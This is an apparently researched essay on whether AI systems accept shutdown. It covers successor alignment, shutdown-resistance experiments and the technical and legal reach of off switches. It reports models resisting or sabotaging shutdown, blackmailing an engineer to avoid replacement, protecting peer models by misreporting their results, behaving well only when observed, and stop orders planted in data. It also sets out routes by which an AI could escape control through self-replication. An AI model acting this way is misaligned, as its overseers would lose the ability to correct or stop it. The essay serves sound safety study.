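Soares and colleagues doubt that a penalty for building systems without shutdown buttons would solve this, since the agent could look for loopholes, such as adapting an existing program. An agent told to pass on acceptance of shutdown above all else might neglect its work to keep checking its off switch. It is also unclear how the agent's helpers should respond to a shutdown order. Stopping every machine on a building site at once may endanger people nearby, but if the agent first dismantles what it has built, parts of it have to keep running for hours or days.

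### Would an agent pass the property on?

Soares and colleagues trace the argument that agents preserve their goals to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent judges a proposed change by the goals it has now. If it wants to count grains of sand and considers rewriting itself to collect seashells, it predicts that fewer grains will get counted, so it keeps its goal. It has the same reason to give its goal to a successor.

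This is reassuring if accepting shutdown is one of the things the agent values. Suppose an AI can build a successor that scores 100 at research and ignores shutdown orders, or one that scores 95 and obeys them. If the AI gives 20 extra points to any successor that people can shut down, it rates the obedient one at 115 and builds it. If the AI only refrains from blocking its own shutdown button, it gives no extra points and builds the successor that ignores shutdown orders. It can do so without breaking any rule it learned in training.

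An AI that values obedience might value only its own obedience, not that of the systems it builds. Training rewards an AI for its own behavior, so it could learn "I stop when told" instead of "whatever is running stops when told". An AI that learned either rule would pass a test in which someone orders it to stop. Developers could distinguish the two by asking the AI to write a helper program and checking whether the program responds to a stop command.

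Omohundro also expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that a complete redesign requires a precise model of the current system, especially its utility function. An AI that had learned in training to accept shutdown would then have to work out whether accepting it was one of its goals or a defect in how it pursued them. Thornley's design seems especially vulnerable to this kind of redesign, since no single utility function can represent its agent's preferences. If such an agent rewrote itself to follow a single utility function, it would lose the feature that made it safe.

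Goal preservation also works against correction. If developers accidentally give an agent the wrong goal, it has a reason to keep them from fixing the mistake, even if it knows what they intended. A corrigible agent would have to protect its willingness to accept correction while letting people change everything else.

### Trusting a more capable successor

An AI that wants to pass on its acceptance of shutdown must also have a way to tell whether it has succeeded. *New report* (2015), which announces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes this difficulty as the Vingean principle. If an agent could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor. The agent can therefore reason about the successor only abstractly, much as a weak chess player can expect a grandmaster to win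 without knowing which moves will be played.

A proof would be one abstract reason for trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that approve a successor only if they can prove that its conclusions will be true. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent as tiling itself when it creates similar or slightly better versions, which then do the same. The obstacle is Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent system of logic can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An agent that requires this kind of proof can fully trust only a successor with a weaker logic than its own, and that successor's successor would need a weaker logic still.

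Fallenstein and Soares think real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs, though they considered proofs the best available model of how such agents reason. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski sketches results for agents that maximise expected utility instead. He adds that an AI might remove its safeguards by influencing people as well as by modifying itself, so checking a successor's code isn't enough.

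Developers today rely on training and testing, and an AI building its own successor would probably do the same. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that the AI could start with a successor only slightly more capable than itself, which it could still trust, and reuse the methods that had worked on the AI itself. Small steps should make each check easier, but acceptance of shutdown would have to survive more of them.

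### Fifty generations

If each generation independently has a 99 per cent chance of keeping its predecessor's acceptance of shutdown, the chance that this acceptance lasts 50 generations is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent.

| Chance that one generation keeps it | Chance that it lasts 10 generations | Chance that it lasts 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

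Acceptance of shutdown would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting 50 generations only if the chance of losing it in each generation were no more than about 1 in 5,000. Fifty generations would take 50 years at one a year, but less than a year at one a week.

The doubtful assumption is that generations are independent. If developers built every model afresh, a fault in the 12th would not carry over to the 13th. The 50th model would then have a 99 per cent chance of accepting shutdown, and an average of 0.5 of the 50 models would be faulty. But if a faulty model writes its successor's training data, and perhaps its tests, the successor can inherit the fault. If every later model inherits it, the 50th has only a 61 per cent chance of accepting shutdown, and an average of 11 of the 50 don't accept it.

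The odds may also get worse as successors become harder to understand. If the chance of failure starts at 1 per cent and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each generation, the property has only about a 17 per cent chance of lasting all 50. Dependence between generations can also help. If the only uncertainty is whether a training method works, with a 99 per cent chance that it works for all generations and a 1 per cent chance that it works for none, then 50 generations are as safe as one. The 61 per cent figure is therefore not a forecast, but it shows that a small risk can become a large one when repeated many times. Developers could make models less likely to inherit flaws by having people, or an older model they trust, write the tests for each new model.

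### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through training data that shows no visible sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the experiment. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the answers, which contain nothing about cats. After this training, the student is more likely to choose the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

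According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), students can inherit misalignment as well as harmless preferences in this way, even after researchers filter out every meaningful trace of the trait. The paper demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that a student may acquire a trait related to the teacher's, which a test for the teacher's own trait can miss. A developer who trains the next model on one model's output might therefore pass on the first model's attitude to shutdown, even after deleting every passage about shutdown.

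However, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights, and that only some traits transfer. An updated version of an existing model could start from the same weights, but a successor trained from scratch would not. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, the danger is much smaller when developers train the whole model.

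A favourite animal is also a much simpler trait than a willingness to be switched off, and willingness might pass to a student model as easily as resistance. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that work on subliminal learning covers a single round of training, so it doesn't establish what would happen over 50 rounds. The experiments do undermine the assumption that a fault stays in one generation as long as the data look clean.

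*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also offers a way to look for such traits without knowing what they are. The teacher generates several datasets, and researchers train copies of the same base model on each and examine how the weights change. This would suit a self-improvement loop better than filtering, because developers may not know which fault to look for.

### Would an AI refuse to build a successor?

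The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI unable to align its successors would avoid building them, because a smarter successor would threaten it for the same reasons that a smarter AI threatens people. Anyone who accepts the standard arguments about AI risk should therefore expect a capable AI to accept them too. Salib credits the economist Joshua Gans with an earlier, formal version of the idea.

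Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It could train a successor with the same reward, but the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead. The two AIs would then compete for metal. The first AI can't simply copy its values into the successor, because they are spread across billions of numbers that neither it nor anyone else can interpret.

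Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which three abilities appear: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the result. He expects AI to recognise the risk first and solve alignment last, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance the technology, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts a plateau at roughly human level, at least if the AI systems get to decide, during which people could try to solve alignment before AI improves further. If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, an AI might improve itself at once, but people would probably have solved alignment already.

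One weakness is that an AI can recognise a risk and still have good reason to take it. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 10 by its own standards if it stays as it is. A successor would achieve 1,000 by those standards if it shared the AI's goals and 0 if it didn't. Building the successor is then worthwhile whenever the chance of shared goals is above 1 per cent. The threshold is even lower if the AI expects its developers to replace it next month, because it would then achieve less by staying as it is.

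Some improvements, such as faster chips, also carry little risk of changing an AI's goals. Salib concedes that these are safer for the AI, though he thinks people would be more likely to notice them, and that a very large increase in speed might change the AI's goals anyway. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the opposite view to Salib's. It predicts that AI systems that can improve themselves will do so, though not necessarily in ways people would like, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal.

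Nearly every AI system able to build a successor would also have to refuse to do so. If there were 30 such systems and each independently had a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all would refuse would be about 21 per cent. Salib answers that there may be only a few such systems at first, and that AI systems could coordinate better than people do, for instance by showing one another their code.

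But AI systems may not get to decide whether self-improvement goes ahead. In 2024 Salib observed that GPT-4 could readily explain the risk but didn't seem very good at AI research. By 2026 models were doing much of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, and progress had not levelled off. *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* concedes that its argument is probably insufficient for current systems because they lack agency and have limited autonomy. If a model did refuse, the company could retrain it or give the work to another model.

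Salib suggests that AI systems might then stop people from improving AI by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. One reason he gives is that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Such sabotage might limit a takeoff, but the AI's motive would partly be to avoid being switched off. An AI that accepted shutdown would have one less reason to limit the takeoff.

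## Do today's models accept being switched off?

Today's models usually stop when the order is clear and they can check who sent it. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by ordering them to stop while they were working. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol disobeyed at most 0.3 per cent of the orders on any set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model that anyone can download, disobeyed 11.7 per cent on one set. The seven did not include OpenAI's Astra.

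Experiments in 2025 found far more resistance to shutdown. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so those rates are out of date. But researchers still disagree about why the models resisted, and that disagreement also affects how to interpret the newer results.

### Palisade's maths problems

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a list of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. A model counted as resisting if it interfered with the shutdown and carried on. OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of the first 100 runs, according to Palisade's July 2025 account, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*.

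Nobody had told o3 to allow the shutdown, so it was arguably just trying to finish its task. Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three models still resisted in some runs, all of them OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once given the instruction, and Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted with or without it. Even when the instruction said to allow shutdown with the task unfinished, OpenAI's codex-mini resisted in 47 per cent of runs.

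Palisade's later paper, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, covered thirteen models. As Thorstad summarises it, the three most capable (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they had no instruction about it. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent of runs after Palisade made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

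An instruction to allow shutdown worked worse in the system prompt, where developers put their standing rules, than in the user's request. OpenAI trains its models to give the system prompt priority, so the instruction should have worked better there, and Palisade could not explain why it didn't. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a one-week check by an outside researcher, who put the instruction in the system prompt and ran OpenAI's o4-mini 100 times. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's 1,000. This confirms the behaviour, though perhaps at a lower rate.

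Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog on patrol and could see a person press a shutdown button. The model resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Ten trials are too few to show that the two rates differ, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. In simulation, an instruction to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but didn't end it.

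### Unclear instructions or self-preservation?

Rajamanoharan and Nanda proposed a simpler explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). They argue that the models had been given two conflicting instructions and couldn't tell which took priority. The researchers rebuilt the maths test and read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply after an advance warning, it was trying to finish the task or save its work. They then changed the conditions and ran each version 1,000 times.

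| Conditions for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

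Their measure is stricter than Palisade's. A model that tried to hand in its answers early failed, so the first row doesn't mean that Gemini fought the shutdown in 93 per cent of runs. The perfect scores are more informative, because having no failures in 1,000 runs makes a true failure rate above about 0.3 per cent unlikely. A wish to survive should have appeared in the fourth row. With the clarified instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs, and o4-mini also complied in all 100 runs that BlueDot Impact reports.

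Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the maths test is evidence that unclear instructions can lead to accidental harm, but only weak evidence that models have their own agenda. They don't claim that their wording would work in other settings.

Palisade's researchers mostly agree about the motive, and in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* they call a survival drive only one hypothesis, and mostly not a good explanation. But they don't think ambiguous instructions explain everything. Their clearest instruction didn't stop every model from resisting, harder maths problems made almost no difference, and ambiguity doesn't explain why the instruction worked less well in the system prompt. Google DeepMind's team found Palisade's wording less effective than their own, but didn't test Grok 4, which had resisted the most.

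One of Palisade's results does look like self-preservation. When Palisade warned models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, every model it tested resisted shutdown more. But Palisade thinks the models probably recognised the situation as fictional. A reader of its post also rewrote the instructions so that a model earned points for shutting down, and found that adding a very similar warning made no noticeable difference.

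Evidence that models resist shutdown in order to finish a task is less reassuring than it may sound, because the coffee robot disables its switch for the same reason. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post makes a similar argument and expects such reasoning to become stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. One of the researchers replies that when a goal comes from a prompt, the prompt can also say that shutdown takes precedence. A model with a lasting goal of its own might ignore that rule. The maths test can't show whether it would, because the goal in that test always came from the prompt. The researchers would expect more resistance if developers had trained the goal into the model.

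Thorstad objects that Palisade studied a single task in which nothing serious could go wrong, so its results provide little evidence about whether an AI would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. He also attributes the resistance largely to Grok 4, but that is true only of the runs with an instruction to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, leading models from two companies resisted nearly every time, and people who have to stop an AI in an emergency may not have written the right instruction beforehand.

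### Models facing replacement

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, sixteen models worked for fictional companies. Each had a harmless business goal and could send emails without approval. The models then faced either replacement by a newer version or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with their goal. In at least some cases, models from every developer acted against the company when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal.

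In the best-known case, Claude Opus 4 saw emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it often tried to blackmail the engineer. Simon Willison's post, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes this case from the model's system card, the report Anthropic published with it. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, a newsletter of chatbot-written summaries, gives blackmail rates of up to 96 per cent for several models in the hardest scenarios. It adds that models facing replacement sometimes misbehaved even without an assigned goal.

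Anthropic designed these scenarios so that misbehaviour was the only way out, so the rates don't estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. *The Law of Stop* (2026) likewise says that shutdown experiments in general show that a behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

In March 2026 another Google DeepMind team traced much of the scheming in such tests to prompts that stressed how important the goal was. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models from being shut down* that scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing without that language, which businesses almost never use. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about a takeoff, since a company racing a competitor might well tell its AI researchers that their goal is vital. The explanation also does not easily account for Anthropic's runs without an assigned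 goal. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* extends the ambiguity explanation to blackmail, but acknowledges that models in Anthropic's tests went on blackmailing even when their prompts included explicit safety warnings.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models for self-preservation without giving them anything to sabotage. They asked a model whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. The model answered twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as the candidate to replace it. It showed the bias if it recommended keeping the old system when it was that system, but installing the new one when it was the candidate.

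Across 1,000 scenarios, the share in which a model recommended itself both as the system in use and as the proposed replacement ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4. It was above 40 per cent for 13 of the 23 models. A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, but it would recommend the other system in both roles just as often, and the researchers found that extremely rare. The bias was strongest when the two systems' scores were less than two percentage points apart. When models were the system in use, they often invented costs of switching that they dismissed when they were the replacement.

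The models may be role-playing a job candidate, arguing for themselves as a human applicant would, without any interest in whether they keep running. But the results are still a good reason not to ask a model whether to replace it, a decision required in every generation of a self-improvement loop. The bias was weaker when the prompt presented the successor as a continuation of the same system, as one would expect from an agent that cares about its goals rather than its survival.

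### Protecting other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models protect each other from shutdown. A model had to evaluate another AI, its peer, or manage the files containing the peer's weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the peer's shutdown. The model had information about how well the two had worked together, but no instruction to protect the peer. All eight models protected peers in some runs, for instance by misreporting the peer's results or interfering with its shutdown.

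Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash interfered in 99.7 per cent of runs when it had worked well with the peer. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and called the shutdown unethical. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team didn't know what caused the behaviour. The prompts hadn't stressed the importance of any goal, so Google DeepMind's explanation for the earlier scheming doesn't apply.

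Models also resisted their own shutdown more often when they knew that a peer existed. For Gemini 3 Pro, the rate rose from 1 to 31 per cent. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes a separate experiment in which the rate rose from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Testing an agent alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often it would resist shutdown in a company that runs thousands of agents together, like those in the attack on Hugging Face.

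*Peer-preservation in LLMs* reports an attempt to repeat the main results with five of the models. In most scenarios, the models again protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones, but some of the rates were very different. The results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it reran that model with the same set-up, perhaps because Google had changed the model. A published rate for a model that runs on a company's servers can become out of date without anyone outside the company knowing why.

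The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. This makes solidarity among AI systems an unlikely explanation and suggests that the models were generally reluctant to harm colleagues. That reluctance would still be a problem for developers who rely on one AI to report another's faults.

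More reasoning did not consistently make models more willing to allow shutdown. In the replication, it increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2. In Palisade's maths test, a higher reasoning setting more than doubled o4-mini's resistance. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, a higher setting reduced the bias of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, from 69.8 to 37.9 per cent.

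The replication also tracked a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The total rate of misbehaviour across four categories fell only slightly, from 16.3 per cent after the first stage to 15.1 per cent after the last. But the rate of moving a peer's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 per cent, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. A developer who measured only the first behaviour would have concluded that training was solving the problem. These results come from one small model and may not apply to others.

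### Orders to stop in the middle of a job

Biyani and colleagues cut off recordings of AI agents doing programming work partway, inserted an order to stop and let the model choose its next step. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions of real developers' work. Seven models each received six different orders at ten points in every recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could also ask the test system to check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its authorised operator.

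The models disobeyed 0.8 per cent of orders on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the real sessions. In a smaller set of runs, the models received the same orders with no way to check them. The researchers also hid fake orders in files and other data that the agents read. The right response to these was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Disobeyed when it could check the order | Disobeyed when it couldn't | Stopped for a fake order |
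|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When models couldn't check whether a stop order was genuine, those that obeyed genuine orders most readily also tended to obey fake ones. An outsider could easily disable an agent like Gemini 3.1 Pro by leaving a stop order where the agent would read it. Fable 5 was hard to fool, but it disobeyed nearly a quarter of genuine orders when it couldn't check them and almost none when it could. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be caution about who is giving the order, and developers can reduce it by giving operators a way to prove who they are.

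Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all the disobedience. In the real sessions, about 61 per cent of the disobedient responses came after the check had confirmed the order. About a quarter of the disobedient responses in those sessions put the task first. When one order to stop mentioned that Kimi K3's computing budget was nearly used up, the model took the order as a reason to finish quickly. A model's stated reason may not be the real one, and on SWE-bench about half of the disobedient responses gave no reason.

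Disobedience is also easy to miss. In the runs without a check, 77 per cent of disobedient responses neither refused nor asked for a delay, and the agent went on working, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would overlook most of them. But *The Law of Stop* points out that a model's output only becomes an action through the program that runs the model. People who control that program can end it without the model's agreement, so a disobedient response in a test doesn't mean they couldn't have stopped the agent.

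### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently, and not always better. In the Google DeepMind experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of non-compliant runs. When the model was told in advance to allow shutdown, there were fewer non-compliant runs, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89 per cent of them. If the model took the shutdown for an obstacle in a puzzle, the suspicion made it resist more. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports the opposite effect in Anthropic's replacement scenarios, where models showed more self-preservation when their reasoning described the situation as real. Tests can therefore overstate or understate how much models would resist in actual use.

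Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests harder to recognise as tests. Two other AI models estimated the probability that each transcript came from a test. The benchmark transcripts scored above 0.9 even before the order to stop. The recordings of real work scored 0.43 before the order and 0.79 after it, close to the average of 0.81 for genuine transcripts in a separate collection. Such recordings are a promising basis for shutdown tests, although the two models' estimates may differ from the tested model's own.

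These tests also cover only what a model does after someone has given the shutdown order. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent would count as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never giving the order. Anthropic's blackmail scenarios did let models try to prevent a shutdown, but they used 2025 models and a plot that left the models few other choices.

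## What would a working off switch have to reach?

People can stop a model that ignores a shutdown order by cutting the power or ending the program that runs it, but only on machines they control. An AI company can do this on its own servers, but not on a customer's servers, a laptop in another country or a machine that one of its agents has broken into. An off switch therefore has to reach several groups of machines, each controlled by different people.

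| What has to stop | Who can stop it | Likely speed | What puts it out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One running agent | Whoever runs it | Seconds | Programs it has started elsewhere |
| A company's whole service | The company, or a government with power over it | Minutes to hours | Other firms that run the model themselves |
| Stored weights | Everyone who holds a copy | Minutes for each known copy | Publication or theft |
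| Copies on other people's machines | The owner of each machine | Days or weeks | Hidden copies, and copies that spread again |
| Data centres and chips | Owners, power companies, governments | Minutes for one site, far longer worldwide | Chips abroad, or chips nobody has recorded |

The speeds are rough estimates and leave out the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do.

### From one agent to a whole service

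Stopping a single agent is easy. NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* reports that Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* likewise quotes Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American policy research organisation, as calling a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", since it can mean unplugging a cable.

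Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, divides AI systems into three levels of complexity. At the first level, one operator fully controls a centralised system, and an emergency stop is possible in theory and in practice. At the other two, AI programs have permission to act on other software, files and machines, which makes stopping everything much harder.

An agent's helper programs can keep running after the agent stops. If the agent started them through accounts with three cloud providers, its operator has to find those accounts and persuade each provider to close them. A working off switch therefore needs a reliable record of everything the agent starts, as well as a way to cut its power.

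A company can also close a whole service. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI closed the one its training environments ran on. Governments can block access from outside. Roll Call's *ai companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued export controls around June 2026 that temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models. The controls worked because Anthropic falls under American law and ran the models itself. But Thierry Poibeau of the French research agency CNRS told AFP that nobody controls AI as a whole, because many companies run different software and services.

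### Why nobody can recall published weights

When an AI service closes, the model's weights are still in storage. A company that has kept them secret can lock them away or delete them. If it has published them, everyone who downloaded them has a complete copy that runs without contacting the company, so the company can't disable those copies by cutting off access. Websites can remove the weights, but that only prevents new downloads from those sites.

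Later repairs don't reach the downloaded copies either. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that developers can't patch weaknesses in a model they no longer host. Users can easily remove the model's trained refusals and disable any monitoring that came with it. They could presumably remove a trained willingness to shut down just as easily, so designing or training a model to accept shutdown protects people only while someone responsible holds the weights.

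Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best. In July 2026 AISI reported that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If every leading company had shut down its closed models that summer, anyone with enough chips could still have run a model roughly half a year behind them on cyber tasks.

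Half a year could make a much larger difference in capability during a takeoff. If capability doubled every 30 days, the leading model would be about 64 times as capable as one from six months earlier. Shutting it down would then achieve a great deal, provided nobody had published or stolen its weights.

### Copies on other people's machines

Papernot described a case in which an AI helps to spread a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. People would then have to stop the copies on every device at the same time, because any that survived could replace the rest. If people removed 99 per cent of 10,000 copies and the remaining 100 doubled every day, there would be 10,000 again within a week.

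How to stop the worm also depends on what it carries. If it is a small program that queries a model on a company's server, the company can cut it off from the model by closing the service. If it carries the model's weights, closing the service has no effect, but each copy needs a machine powerful enough to run the model. Most household computers couldn't run today's largest models, so the copies would be concentrated in places where people can look for them.

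AISI's RepliBench tasks test the abilities a model would need to spread in this way. The model would have to obtain its weights, obtain compute, copy itself onto that compute and stay there. In one task, a model has to pass financial services' identity checks, and in another it has to buy compute from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

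A real escape would be harder than the tasks behind these figures, which are simplified and in which AISI replaces real services such as payment processors with simulations where possible. A model would also have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. If each of four stages had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only 13 per cent of the time. The true figure was probably lower, because the models did best at getting money and compute and struggled with the later stages. But a model that could make ten undetected attempts at 13 per cent each would have about a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the risk depends heavily on whether people catch the early failures.

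AISI argues that a model that can't perform all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but it doesn't claim that a model that can perform them all would succeed. Its review of models released up to October 2025 found no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

No post on AISI's blog up to 26 October 2026 gives a newer success rate, and the 2025 figure probably understates what current models can do. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such an attack hides code in software that other people install, which can give the attacker access to machines it doesn't control. During one of AISI's own cyber evaluations, agents also took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had pursued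 a supply-chain attack. Neither case shows a model copying its own weights, but both involve skills it would need to do so.

### Stopping the chips

Every copy of a model has to run on a chip, so cutting power to that chip stops the copy even when nobody knows what the software is doing. The difficulty is knowing which chips to cut power to. Governments could track advanced chips by monitoring shipments and requiring the chips to report their location, but a smuggled chip would be missing from the records.

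Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that makers could build a keep-alive signal into each data-centre chip. The chip would stop unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. The authorities could then stop all the chips in a region by withholding the signal, without having to find a rogue copy. The method would not affect chips already in use without the feature, and engineers would have to prevent owners from removing it from new ones.

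A keep-alive signal would also be an attractive target. Attackers could block the messages to stop every hospital and bank that relied on those chips, or forge them to keep a rogue AI running after the authorities had tried to stop it. Smaller switches have the same weakness. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, agents obeyed fake stop orders.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list two further dangers of an off switch. A misaligned AI might use the switch to shut down other AI systems, perhaps including those that monitor it. Officials might use the switch to seize power illegitimately. Requiring several independent authorities to approve a shutdown would be one defence, but it would lengthen the response lag.

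### RAND's three last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three methods that the United States might be able to use, alone and at short notice, to stop a rogue AI that had already spread around the world.

The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below. A field of 50,000 volts per metre, the usual benchmark for the pulse's peak, would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which can ruin small components. But a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and data centres may offer similar protection. Each explosion produces a field near the peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the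 explosions for an attack. The pulse would also have to harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to fight it, but people depend on the same power grids as the AI.

Shutting down the internet would keep the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

- Routing: the largest network operators could all withdraw the announcements that tell other networks where to send traffic. Most of these operators are probably outside the United States.
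- Names: the system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. Without these servers most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the names.
- Cables: people could disconnect the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables. This would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would still work.

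Even a complete success would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise that work without the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to release other AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs, while "hunter/killer" programs would look for it and delete it. Both are speculative, and people could lose control of them too.

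Vermeer concludes that none of these methods is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such an AI from spreading is far more important than finding a way to stop it later. He excluded local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which he considers better when people know where the AI is. He also assumed that the country acting had made no agreements beforehand, so the study does not assess how well countries could do if they had prepared together.

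### An off switch for the whole field

Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, want governments to make those preparations. They use "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means for a legitimate authority to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, possibly for decades. That authority might be the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries. It would need to find unsafe projects quickly, shut them down and prevent new ones.

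The proposed switch has several levels, which could differ in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers. In an emergency, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's control, the first stage would deal with the immediate danger. A pause of months or years would follow, and then perhaps a long moratorium. MIRI's researchers think a halt will eventually be necessary, but argue that people who disagree should still want the option of halting.

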